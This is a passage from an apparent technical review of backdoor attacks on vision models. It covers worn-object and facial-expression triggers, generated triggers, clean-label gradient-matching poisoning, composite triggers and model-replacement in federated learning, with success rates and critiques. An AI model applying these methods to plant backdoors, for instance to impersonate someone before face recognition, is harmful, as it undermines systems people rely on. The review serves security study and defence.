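| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% | 97% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% | 85% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% | 68% |
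| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% | not tested |

An unpoisoned network scores about 10% on this measure, presumably on the target's own photographs. Wenger and colleagues report that every object except earrings scored above 90%, but white tape on DenseNet did not.

On VGG16, the attack's success rate with the six objects other than earrings rose quickly and levelled off at 98% or more once the attacker had poisoned 15 to 25% of the training data. Earrings reached only 80% at a poisoning rate of 40%, and by then clean accuracy had fallen to about 75%. Earrings did worse mainly because they sit at the edge of the face.

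The sunglasses and the bandana also kept high success rates when the researchers blurred or compressed the test photographs or added noise to them, even where this noticeably reduced the network's accuracy on photographs without a trigger. On stills from new phone videos of the volunteers, the bandana worked 95% of the time.

### Fifty faces or a quarter of the data

Chen and colleagues poisoned less than 0.01% of their training set and Wenger and colleagues 15 to 25% of theirs, but the two attacks used about the same number of poisoned examples. The percentages differ by a factor of more than a thousand mostly because the clean datasets differed in size. Wenger and colleagues trained on 428 clean photographs (80% of their 535), so they had to add only about 75 photographs with the object to reach a poisoning rate of 15%, and about 143 to reach 25%. Chen and colleagues used 57 pasted faces,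 and between 20 and 200 examples in the physical test.

The shares of poisoned photographs within the target class are further apart. Each volunteer had about 43 clean training photographs, so at a poisoning rate of 25%, more than three quarters of the photographs labeled with the target's name showed someone wearing the trigger, compared with roughly a tenth in Chen and colleagues' study.

Several other differences make it hard to say which trigger was easier to learn. Chen and colleagues pasted the same picture of glasses onto every face, whereas a worn object looks different in each photograph. Their confidence threshold also made it harder for an attack to count as a success. Their physical test used people whose faces the network had never seen, while Wenger and colleagues tested new photographs of the ten volunteers from the training data. Wenger's near-perfect results show that the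 trigger carries over to new photographs of known people. It might work less well on a stranger in the same sunglasses, as it did on three of the five friends in Chen's test.

The version with 75 people is a better guide to what a dishonest contributor could do. Wenger and colleagues added photographs of 65 public figures, which the attacker could not alter, to their volunteers' photographs. They poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs and made one of the public figures the target. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos worked nearly as well as before, but the dot stickers became erratic, with a standard deviation of 12 points between targets, and the success rate for white tape fell to 68%. In a few further tests with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

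This partly answers the objection that ten labels make an easy problem. But the study still had only ten volunteers, six of them white and three Asian, and every network had learned about faces from other data before the researchers retrained its last few layers. Training a whole network on the poisoned collection may give different results.

### Pasted glasses as a substitute for worn ones

Persuading many people to pose in the same sunglasses is a lot of work for an attacker. Wenger and colleagues therefore photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean photographs. They trained networks with these edited images as the only poisoned data, at poisoning rates of up to 40%, and then tested them on volunteers wearing the real objects. The attack's success rates closely followed those for pasted objects.

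Chen and colleagues needed real photographs as well as edited ones. They used unfamiliar faces and glasses at a fifth of their natural opacity, and either could explain the difference. It seems safe to conclude that pasted objects can be enough when they are opaque and numerous, but not that they are always enough.

Later work replaced pasting with generative models, which redraw part of a picture according to a written instruction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) automated the whole procedure in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. A language model proposes objects that would look natural in the pictures, an image editor draws the chosen object into each picture, and a model that can interpret images rejects failed edits. The inserted object differs in shape, angle and lighting from picture to picture, as a real one would.

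They tested green glasses on face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They poisoned 1% of a training set of about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people. The table compares three triggers on edited images, on edited images that they printed and photographed again, and on 50 new photographs of people with the trigger on their faces.

| Trigger in the training data | Edited images | Printed and photographed | Worn |
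|---|---|---|---|
| Green glasses drawn by a generative model | 91.07% | 83.96% | 80.52% |
| The same green glasses in every image | 91.30% | 59.17% | 63.31% |
| Chessboard patch | 84.79% | 58.08% | 68.78% |

The two kinds of green glasses worked equally well as triggers on edited images, but the varied, generated ones worked much better in front of a camera. The researchers attribute this to variety, since a network that has seen many versions of the glasses depends less on any one appearance. That explanation is plausible, but the generated glasses also look more realistic, and the comparison does not separate the effects of variety and realism.

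A poisoning rate of 1% means about 5,000 poisoned photographs under one name, in a collection that averages 47 photographs per person. Anyone who counted the photographs of each person would probably notice the excess.

Wang and colleagues also used dog harnesses as a trigger to make a classifier mistake the breed. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 89.7% of images with a harness edited in, but on only 61% of photographs with a real harness. Poisoning 30% of the training set raised success on the real harnesses to 83%. Forty people who tried to tell the edited images from genuine photographs of dogs in harnesses were wrong 51.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

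### Sunglasses in federated learning

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) uses sunglasses edited into photographs as the trigger in an attack on federated learning, in which participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. The server never sees the photographs, so it cannot check them for mislabelled faces.

The task was to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey. The researchers divided 8,000 photographs of celebrities equally among eight participants, two of them malicious. Each malicious participant had 300 photographs with black sunglasses added by an image editor and the label "black hair". The researchers threw out edits with distorted faces or inconsistent lighting.

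The attack goes beyond data poisoning because the malicious participants also changed their training loss. They added one term that pushes apart the network's internal representations of the same face with and without sunglasses, and another that keeps their parameters close to the shared model's, so that the server is less likely to reject them.

When the server averaged all contributions, the attack succeeded 81.3% of the time on one network and 91.7% on another. Ordinary training on the same poisoned images, without the extra terms, did almost as well, with 77.2% and 91.6%, so the sunglasses and the labels were evidently enough to plant the backdoor. The extra terms mattered mostly when the server filtered the contributions. Under a rule that keeps only the contributions most similar to one another, success on the first network was 84.5% with the extra terms and 52.1% without them, though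 clean accuracy was also ten points lower with them.

All these rates are for sunglasses edited into images of new faces. The rate for Wang and colleagues' green glasses was about ten points lower when people actually wore them than when they were edited in, and a similar drop for these sunglasses would not be surprising.

### Objects in front of a detector

An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and names it. An attacker can use a trigger to make boxes disappear, so that the system misses the objects, or to make the detector give everything the wrong name. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier physical attacks of this kind mostly relied on photographs that the attackers staged by hand with real objects.

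They tried generated objects instead, on a detector for 20 kinds of everyday things. Their triggers were a lemon, a butterfly and a beach ball, so this is evidence about objects a person could carry rather than wear. With 10% of the training images poisoned, 96% to 98% of boxes vanished from edited test images, depending on the trigger. When the aim was to make the detector mislabel objects as "aeroplane", 81% to 85% of boxes got that label.

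In 100 photographs with a real lemon, the attack meant to hide objects removed 97.9% of boxes, and the attack meant to relabel them as aeroplanes changed 69.7%. Doubling the poisoning rate raised the relabelling figure to 76.8% but didn't change the other. The researchers argue that hiding objects is easier because most of a detector's training examples are background, and the attack only has to add the object to them. To relabel an object, the detector must still find it in the right place, and it has far fewer examples to learn that from.

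### Poisoned photographs without the object

In all these attacks on faces, someone looking through the training data could find strangers in glasses under the target's name. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, removed both the strangers and the glasses from the poisoned images, much as Saha and colleagues had done with a patch. Their poisoned images are correctly named photographs of the target person with a faint perturbation added.

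The attack is meant for one wearer. An employee might want a camera to take him for the chief executive whenever he puts on a certain pair of sunglasses. The attacker needs access to the training data, knowledge of the network's design and photographs of the employee in the sunglasses, which never enter the training set. The most effective version chooses the perturbations δ, each limited to ε per pixel, to minimise

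$$1-\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

Here L_poison is the loss on the perturbed photographs of the executive, labelled with the correct name, and L_adv is the loss on photographs of the employee in sunglasses, labelled with the executive's name. Each gradient ∇_θ gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the parameters θ change. The expression is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the harmless-looking photographs then changes the network in the same way as training on the mislabelled ones would.

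The researchers took 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers with seven accessories, and tested sunglasses as the trigger on five random pairs of wearer and target. They perturbed 10% of the target's photographs, which is around 1% of the training set if everyone has a similar number of photographs. With ε at 16/255, the attack succeeded between 97.8% and 100% of the time for all five pairs.

At 8 steps, where the perturbations are harder to see, success ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the pair. For one pair, nominally identical settings gave 51.4% in one comparison and 25.3% in another. Smoothing the perturbations helped a great deal, raising success for another pair from 51.9% to 97.8%.

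The ranking of the objects also varied from pair to pair. At 8 steps, a face mask worked 93.7% of the time for one pair and 58.5% for another, while a fake beard worked 71.1% of the time for the first pair and 97.8% for the second. Dao and colleagues think an object works best when it hides what the network uses to recognise the wearer and resembles something in the target's photographs. A tennis ball next to a cat hides little of the cat, and it succeeded as a trigger at most 36.3% of the time in their tests.

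Adding correctly labeled photographs of the target in the sunglasses instead failed completely for four of the five pairs. In the fifth, it succeeded 81.5% of the time when such photographs made up 10% of the target's photographs. But even without poisoning, the network misidentified that wearer as the target in 26.2% of photographs. The target wore eyeglasses in some of the clean photographs, and the researchers believe the network had linked glasses with that person. Sharif and colleagues suspected something similar about the one glasses wearer in their data.

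The poisoned photographs contain traces of the object too faint for people to notice. When Dao and colleagues amplified the perturbations, the outlines of sunglasses, a beard or a tennis ball appeared. The poison therefore shares a feature with the later trigger.

### When other people wear the trigger

Innocent people may set off a worn trigger by wearing something similar, a weakness that a secret pixel pattern lacks. If a colleague's new hat makes the system identify her as someone else, the system's owner has a reason to investigate.

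Wenger and colleagues tested whether 26 common accessories would set off backdoors trained on other objects. More than half of the accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that did so most often. The accessories set off the sunglasses backdoor about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

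The reason was that three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. Without these three in the training data, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Correctly labelled faces with ordinary glasses had evidently taught the network that glasses in general do not indicate the target label. This may also be why the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor for Chen and colleagues, whose much larger dataset presumably included many people with glasses.

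An attacker can reduce false activations by adding correctly labelled photographs of people wearing similar objects. When Wenger and colleagues did this with photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, false activations fell sharply but did not stop. In the clean-label attack, false activations occur when someone other than the intended wearer puts on the same sunglasses. At first, the network misidentified 13.9% of photographs of such people as the target. Dao and colleagues reduced this to 2.5% by also penalising perturbations that worked for the wrong wearer. The same change barely helped with lookalike objects. When the trigger was a fake beard, similar objects still activated the backdoor about half the time.

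## Narrowed eyes, green cars and other features of the scene itself

A border officer can ask a traveller to take off sunglasses or a bandana before being photographed, but a smile is harder to rule out. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) therefore looked for triggers in the face itself. For a dating website that recognises people in their profile pictures, they used filters from FaceApp, a popular phone app that alters portraits, because an attacker can edit a picture before uploading it. They used facial movements for an automatic passport gate, which photographs travellers on the spot.

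### Four filters and four facial movements

The researchers applied the filters by hand to photographs of ten celebrities and trained a network from scratch. The filters make a person look older or younger, add makeup, or add a toothy smile. Each changes between 78% and 88% of the image. Yet the filtered portraits scored 94% to 97% for similarity to the originals, compared with 84% for portraits with purple sunglasses, on a measure of the kind that image-search programs use to find near-duplicates. The measure first shrinks each picture to a small grey one, so it probably misses fine wrinkles that a person would notice.

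In this attack, the filter was supposed to work for one person only.

| Filter | Success, 10% poisoning | Clean accuracy, 10% | Success, 15% poisoning | Clean accuracy, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 70.0% | 93.9% | 85.0% | 90.4% |
| Younger | 66.7% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Makeup | 58.3% | 93.0% | 68.4% | 93.4% |
| Smile | 81.8% | 91.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

Sarkar and colleagues do not say whether 10% and 15% are shares of the whole training set or of one class. They also do not say how many test photographs had a filter, but the published percentages match simple fractions, such as 18 out of 19 (94.73%) and 13 out of 19 (68.42%). The tests at the higher poisoning rate therefore probably used about 20 photographs, and those at the lower rate 10 to 12. With 19 photographs, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result) is 75% to 99% for the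 younger filter and 46% to 85% for makeup. These ranges overlap, so the table is weak evidence that one filter is a better trigger than another.

For the facial movements, the researchers needed photographs labelled with both the person's name and the expression. They used CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits with labels for smiling, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. They changed the name label to the target person's on photographs that showed the chosen movement, and retrained part of a large existing network. This time, the trigger was meant to work for anyone who made the movement.

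They tested each movement on only ten photographs. The next table gives the number of successes, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Movement | Success, lower poisoning rate | Success, higher poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, lower and higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural smile | 70% (40–89%) | 90% (60–98%) | 94%, 94% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% (17–69%) | 70% (40–89%) | 87%, 86% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% (40–89%) | 60% (31–83%) | 96%, 94% |
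| Slightly open mouth | 30% (11–60%) | 80% (49–94%) | 96%, 96% |

### What ten photographs can show

Narrowed eyes appear to work less well with more poison, but the drop from 70% to 60% is a single photograph. The other three movements worked better at the higher rate, and Sarkar and colleagues see a general upward trend. That is plausible, but the two intervals overlap even for the open mouth, which improved the most. The researchers also note that the smile filter and the natural smile had about the same success rate, and ask whether an attacker could train with one and attack with the other. The similar rates, about 17 out of 19 and 9 out of 10, do little to answer that question.

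Even these counts may be slightly too high. The ten test photographs seem to show ten different people, including the target, and a network that recognised the target would score one success without any backdoor. But an unpoisoned network would rarely give the target's name to anyone else, so six or more successes out of ten are good evidence that each movement worked as a trigger at the higher rate. We can't tell from these counts which movement works best.

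The poisoning rates that Sarkar and colleagues give, 33% and 50%, appear to be shares of the photographs under the target's name rather than of the whole training set. They had only 20 to 22 clean training photographs of each person, and they mention 10 and 20 poisoned photographs. Ten poisoned photographs added to 20 clean ones make 33%, and 20 added to 20 make 50%.

The poisoned share of the whole training set depends on how many people it contained. There were ten triggered test photographs, one per person, which implies ten people. The 50 clean test photographs also fit that number if there were five of each person. The set would then have 200 to 220 clean training photographs and a poisoning rate of 4.3% to 4.8% in the first case and 8.3% to 9.1% in the second. These rates are well below the 15 to 25% that worn objects needed in the test with ten volunteers, but the two experiments differ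 in too many ways for a fair comparison.

### Purple hair in four photographs out of five

An attacker can make suitable photographs with an editing program instead of searching for them. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) used one to change people's hair. The poisoned photographs keep their correct labels, so the network can easily learn to classify them without relying on the trigger.

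A stronger trigger can make the attack succeed more often, but a meaningless trigger becomes noticeable if it is strengthened too far. Zhu and colleagues first tried this with image warping on 100 classes of everyday photographs, poisoning 80% of the target class. As they strengthened the warp, the success rate rose from about 1% to 60%, but the strongly warped pictures looked wrong. A hairstyle can drastically change a large part of the picture and still look natural.

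Their trigger was a tall, flat-topped hairstyle in purple. The training set had 400 photographs of each of 20 people, and the researchers added this hair to 320 photographs of the target person, which is 80% of the class and 4% of the whole set. The attack succeeded on 78% of test photographs with one network and 81% with another, while clean accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, which uses small squares in the corners, succeeded less than 5% of the time on the same faces. Green hair worked slightly better than purple, at 87%, and a second hairstyle in the same two colours reached 74% and 82%.

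According to Zhu and colleagues, an attribute used as a trigger should have a rare but not abnormal value. If the value is common, correctly named people who share it will contradict the trigger, and if it is abnormal, someone who checks the photographs may not believe them. A purple flat-top meets the first condition better than the second. Any one photograph might pass, but someone who looked through all 400 would find the same striking hair in four out of five. The researchers assume that whoever checks the data doesn't know what the target looks like. The attack also needs many poisoned photographs. With 60% of the target's photographs edited, it succeeded only a little more than half the time.

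The same editing program produced the test photographs, so the experiment didn't test real dyed hair or wigs. These might work less well, as real glasses did.

Animals and household objects have no standard list of attributes like hairstyle or age. For these, Zhu and colleagues used the style of the whole picture as the trigger, making photographs look like oil paintings. They repainted 80% of the pictures in one of 100 classes, or 0.8% of the whole set. The attack succeeded 66% of the time on one network and 59% on the other. Clean accuracy rose by 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points, perhaps because the repainted pictures added useful variety to the training data.

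### A smile that is too wide

A rare value can be an ordinary feature taken to an extreme, as well as a strange one like purple hair. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) used extreme smiles as a trigger. They attacked a program that decides whether a picture of a face is a real photograph or was made by an image generator. The attacker wants generated faces with the trigger to pass as real.

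The generator they used makes each face from a list of numbers, w. Earlier researchers had found directions in the space of these numbers that correspond to particular attributes, so that moving along one of them widens the smile and moving along another raises the age. The trigger is a fixed step in one or both directions:

$$w'=w+\beta_1 a_{\text{smile}}+\beta_2 a_{\text{age}}$$

Here a_smile and a_age are directions of length 1, and the factors β set how far to move along them. A positive β₁ widens the smile and a negative β₂ makes the face younger. Although the step is the same for every face, the resulting smile fits the individual face.

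To see which smiles were rare, the researchers measured how much of the face the mouth takes up. In most ordinary images from their dataset, this share was below 2.5%. They chose smiles beyond the usual range, labelled the generated faces as real and added them to the training data at a poisoning rate of 2.78%. The table shows how success depended on the trigger.

| Smile factor β₁ | Smile only | Smile and younger face |
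|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| 2.5 | 97.7% | 99.3% |

The weaker smile did worse because ordinary generated faces smile too, and their correct label is "fake". Widening the smile reduces the overlap with those faces. So does adding a second unusual attribute. If 5% of faces had such a wide smile and 5% looked that young, only 0.25% would have both, provided the two were independent. (The percentages are made up for illustration, and smiling and youth may well go together in photographs of celebrities.)

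Han and colleagues also added counterexamples, which were the same faces generated without the trigger and correctly labelled "fake". Without these, the detector tended to classify all of the attacker's faces as real, even those without the wide smile. With them, it correctly classified more than 99% of the attacker's faces without the trigger, and its accuracy on the ordinary test images stayed above 99.8%.

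Choosing "real" as the target label helps here, because real photographs of people with huge grins already have that label. Only fake faces with such a grin contradict the backdoor. In face recognition, photographs of anyone with the trigger other than the target contradict it.

The exaggerated smiles looked fairly natural. When 22 people tried to pick out poisoned images, they flagged 14% of those with the smile alone and 9% of those with both the smile and the younger face. They flagged 2% of untouched images, 61% of images with a white square and all images with a cartoon overlay.

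### Cars that become birds

All these attributes have to be edited into the images, at least in the training data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided this by choosing features that some CIFAR-10 photographs already had. They found 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of walls with vertical stripes. They changed the label of these pictures to "bird" and added only a little noise to the images, to help the network generalise.

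A backdoor triggered by a feature of the scene itself, such as a green car, is called a semantic backdoor. Test images need no editing, since any photo of a green car contains the trigger, whether or not the attacker knows about it. An attacker who wants more control over when the backdoor activates can choose something that nobody else has, such as a special hat.

The experiment simulated federated learning with 100 participants, ten of whom contributed to each round of training. Ordinary data poisoning by one participant in one round failed, because averaging with the other contributions removed most of its effect. The researchers therefore had the attacker enlarge its contribution. If G is the shared model and X is the backdoored model that the attacker wants to put in its place, the attacker submits

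$$\tilde L=G+\gamma\,(X-G)$$

The server scales down each participant's change before adding it to G. In this experiment it divided each change by 100, so the attacker set γ to 100 to undo the division. Once the shared model is nearly trained, the other participants' changes are small and roughly cancel out, so the new shared model is close to X.

After a single such contribution, the shared model classified nearly 100% of the test images with the trigger as birds, and its accuracy on the main task was unaffected. The success rate fell as other participants continued training, then rose again before gradually declining. The researchers attribute the early dip to the attacker's small training steps, which produce a backdoored model very close to the old one. The other participants' larger steps first move the shared model away from this backdoored model, but it is likely to return to a solution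 that contains the backdoor.

The striped wall worked better than the green cars, even though Bagdasaryan and colleagues had removed green cars from the data of every participant but the attacker. They suspect that green cars are more like the cars in the other participants' data, so those participants' training is more likely to overwrite the backdoor. They say the attack still succeeds when others have similar pictures, but the model loses the backdoor sooner.

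The near-perfect success rate comes from tests on only three photographs per feature. The attacker trained on all the other pictures of that feature, and the researchers tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three. The result can show that the network recognises those scenes at various angles, but it is little evidence that the backdoor would work on other green cars in other streets.

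The result is also stronger evidence about tampering with a model than about poisoning data. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, tampering with the model through 1% of the participants was as effective as only poisoning the data of 20% of them. The experiment doesn't show whether 30 relabelled cars would be enough to plant a backdoor in a network trained in the normal way on all 50,000 pictures.

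### Searching for triggers in labelled photographs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had only a few dozen suitable pictures, all of one class. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for triggers that appear often and with many classes. They wanted to study physical triggers without staging thousands of photographs, which the test with ten volunteers had required. They reasoned that large public collections already contain many pictures of, say, a pencil on a desk or next to a notebook, and that relabelling those pictures would make the pencil a trigger.

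They used Open Images, whose labels list the objects in each photograph, and ImageNet, for which a program supplied the extra labels. They built a graph from these labels. Each point is a kind of object, and a line joins two kinds that appear in the same photograph. The line's weight is the number of photographs that contain both. An object with many heavy lines makes a good trigger, because it appears often and with many different things.

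The researchers next had to choose classes for the model to learn to tell apart. These should all appear with the trigger but seldom with each other. If jeans are the trigger and guitars often appear with scarves, relabelling the pictures with jeans may also teach the network to associate guitars or scarves with the target label. The researchers therefore removed the weakest lines from the graph and searched for a large group of classes with no remaining lines between them.

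With jeans as the trigger in Open Images, the search found guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, high heels, scarves, skateboards, balloons and horses. Wheels and chairs were other candidate triggers. In ImageNet, the candidates included a chain-link fence, which appears in front of tigers, wallabies and baseball players, and a doormat, which mostly appears under dogs.

The table gives average results for the three leading triggers in Open Images, with 20% of the whole training set poisoned.

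| Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 79% | 0% |
| Poisoned, classes may appear together | 58% | 63% |
| Poisoned, classes seldom appear together | 72% | 68% |

Choosing classes that seldom appear together evidently matters, mainly for clean accuracy. But even the better version succeeded only about two times in three, at a poisoning rate that would make a white patch almost perfectly reliable. With jeans as the trigger, success ranged from 61% to 75% across four network designs. Jeans vary in shade and cut, and a photograph may show only one leg, while a chair can be almost any shape. The task is also harder than recognising ten volunteers, as the 79% accuracy without poisoning shows.

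Labeling mistakes may explain part of the shortfall. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that their search depends on accurate labels and that large public collections often have messy labels. If jeans were the trigger, a picture of a guitarist whose jeans nobody had listed would go into the clean data and weaken the trigger.

### When innocent people smile

An accessory that resembles the trigger can set off a backdoor by accident, and if the trigger were a smile, this would happen constantly. Clean accuracy, as usually measured, doesn't reveal the problem because it covers only inputs without the trigger. When the trigger is something ordinary people do, it can appear in an innocent person's photograph, and the resulting error is counted as a success for the attack.

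Suppose a third of the travellers at a passport gate smile, and a smile sets off the backdoor 90% of the time. The gate would then identify about 30 in every 100 travellers as the same person, and people would notice the problem without a backdoor detector. A green car is a much safer trigger for the attacker because it is rare. A test set of 10,000 images with the same proportion of green cars as CIFAR-10 would contain five or six, and misclassifying them all would lower accuracy by about 0.06 percentage points.

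Accidental activation is sometimes the attacker's goal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, imagine an attacker who wants cars to classify an advertisement as a stop sign.

A second drawback of common features is that clean training examples with the same feature contradict the poisoned ones. The experiments above largely avoided this. Sarkar and colleagues describe clean training data of expressionless faces, so no correctly labelled smiling face competed with the poisoned ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept green cars away from the other participants, and Wenger and colleagues used clean pictures without the trigger object. This is reasonable for studying how backdoors work, and an attacker who controls the whole dataset could do the same. But a contributor who can only add a few pictures to a collection of ordinary portraits can't remove everyone else's smiles, so the success rates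 for smiles and jeans are probably too optimistic for such an attacker.

Wenger and colleagues dropped all the people-related candidates from their search, such as eyes, hands, men and women, because these might easily appear in a picture by chance and activate the backdoor. That seems right, but it is hard to see why jeans and chairs should be much safer. Jeans in street photographs and chairs in pictures of living rooms would set off the backdoor constantly.

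### Two ordinary things together

An attacker can make a rare trigger from common features by requiring two of them at once. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a face-recognition network to label a picture as a third person, C, whenever it showed both A and B. The network was supposed to recognise A and B normally when either appeared alone.

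Making A's face alone the trigger for C would ruin the network's recognition of A, and the owner would notice. Using A and B together avoids this conflict, because clean photographs of A and B teach the network how to label each person alone, but not how to label the pair. At test time, any photographs of the two work, from the front or from the side, because the network has already learned to recognize both people from many pictures.

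To make the poisoned examples, the researchers cut A's face out of one photograph and pasted it next to B's in another. In CIFAR-10, where the object nearly fills each tiny picture, they joined half of one picture to half of another. Both methods leave a visible edge. On CIFAR-10, the network often learned the edge as the trigger and ignored the objects. To fix this, they also joined pictures of the same class and gave them their correct label. Edges then appeared under every label, so they no longer indicated the target label. These same-class pictures made up half of the ordinary training examples in the experiments.

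| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy before and after | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in CIFAR-10 | Two kinds of object | 82.7%, 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Road signs | Two kinds of sign | 94.5%, 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces | Two people | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.3% |
| Faces | Two people beside a third | 99.7%, 99.7% | 81.7% |

In the last row, the researchers added the two trigger faces to the background of a photograph of a third person. The attack succeeded slightly less often, presumably because the third person's features made the network more likely to give the correct name.

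Lin and colleagues describe the poisoned examples for face recognition as a tiny share of the data, 467 of about 600,000 images, or 0.08%. But the data covered 1,283 people, so the poisoned examples would make up about half of the images under the name of a target with an average number of pictures. They would also make up about half of the target class in CIFAR-10, where the researchers used 5,000 poisoned pictures and each class had an average of 5,000 others. The researchers did this deliberately, setting the poisoned share of the whole dataset in inverse proportion to the number of labels.

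They also assumed that the attacker trains the network. Their program made new combinations in every pass through the data and added a term to the loss to keep the network's internal representations of A, B and C well apart. Someone who could only contribute pictures could do neither, so the success rates may not carry over to plain data poisoning.

Attacks on object detectors needed no pasting, because the training photographs already show several objects together. In one example, a person holding an umbrella overhead made the detector report a traffic light. The researchers found enough natural photographs with such combinations to poison on average 0.7% of one standard dataset, 1.1% of a second and 0.2% of a third.

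Lin and colleagues scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately a detector labels and locates objects. On the first dataset, the poisoned detector scored 0.72 on the attacker's false object and 0.57 on ordinary ones. On the other two, it scored 0.68 and 0.54 on the false objects, somewhat below its scores on ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues include these scores in their overall average success of 76.5%, although mean average precision is not a success rate.

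Requiring two features makes accidental triggering rarer only if the two seldom occur together. If each of two people appeared in 1% of a camera's pictures, independently of the other, they would appear together in one picture out of 10,000. But people and umbrellas often appear together, and on a rainy day a street camera would record the umbrella trigger every few seconds. An attacker could pick two things that almost never appear together, but would then have few natural photographs to relabel and would have to go back to pasting pictures together and hiding the edges.

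## What makes a trigger recur reliably in the poisoned data

If an attacker pastes the same white square into every poisoned image, the trigger recurs exactly. Triggers such as smiles, jeans and pairs of people vary from picture to picture and also appear in clean pictures. How reliably a trigger recurs depends on six conditions.

| Condition | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Every poisoned example contains the trigger | Share of poisoned examples that show it |
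| It looks alike across them | Success rate after someone moves, covers or recolours it |
| It goes with one label | Share of training images with the feature that have the target label |
| It is rare in clean data | Share of clean images that show the feature |
| It survives cropping, blur and compression | Success rate on degraded images |
| It lies where the model looks | Success rate with the trigger in different places |

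An attacker or an auditor can count how often a feature appears, and under which labels, before training. The attack's success rate is a less direct measure of how reliably the feature recurs, because an attack can fail for other reasons.

### A trigger in every poisoned example

A poisoned example without the trigger is just a mislabelled picture. If 20 of 100 poisoned faces lacked the sunglasses, the network would have only 80 examples from which to learn the trigger. The other 20 would be strangers labelled with the target's name, and the network could fit them only by linking the name to something else in the pictures, such as their faces. Researchers mostly ensure that every poisoned example contains the trigger instead of testing what happens when some don't. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a model to discard failed edits.

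Random cropping during training can remove a trigger from a poisoned picture. Developers often add a border of 4 pixels to each side of a 32 by 32 picture and then cut out a random 32 by 32 area, so that the network trains on a slightly different version in each pass. A three-by-three square right in the corner of the original picture stays whole in 25 of the 81 possible cuts (31%) and disappears completely in 32 (40%).

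Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, kept cropping from removing the trigger by cropping the pictures first and adding the trigger afterwards. An attacker who only contributes pictures can't choose that order. But the attack can still work if cropping removes the trigger in some training passes, because the same picture is cropped differently in others. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues randomly mirrored their training photographs, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10%, and most of the worn objects still worked as triggers.

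### Two or three pixels to one side

Li and colleagues tested how closely a trigger must match the one in the training data. They poisoned a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set with a three-by-three square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. The trigger worked 100% of the time when the square was in the same corner of the test images, but less than 50% of the time when they moved it by two or three pixels.

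Darkening the grey pixels also sharply reduced the attack's success, but brightening them had little effect. The network had probably learned the contrast between grey and black, which disappears as the grey gets darker.

They then altered whole test images by mirroring them, or by shrinking them a little and filling the gap with a black border in a random position. Both move the trigger. As a remedy for the attacker, they applied the same random changes T to the poisoned images during training, so that the poisoned part of the training loss became

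$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\sum_{(x',t)\in D_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x')),t\big)\Big]$$

In practice, their program picks one random change for each image in each pass. The table gives success rates on VGG-19, one of their two networks.

| Trigger in training | Unaltered | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, fixed | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Square, varied | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
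| Faint square, fixed | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Faint square, varied | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label trigger, fixed | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label trigger, varied | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

If a trigger always appears in the same place, the network learns its position as well as its pattern. The clean-label trigger was unaffected by mirroring only because it is symmetrical.

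Varying the trigger can make an attack less successful when there are few poisoned examples. The clean-label attack poisoned 2.5% of the training set, a tenth of the share for the plain square, and varying its trigger lowered success on unaltered images by almost ten percentage points. The poisoned examples should therefore vary about as much as the trigger will vary in use, and there must be enough of them to cover that range.

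Li and colleagues also printed test images with the square on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The network trained on varied squares labeled every photograph "deer", the target label, while the one trained on fixed squares labeled them correctly. They show only a handful of photographs, but the result is consistent with the table.

### Crooked, covered and recoloured squares

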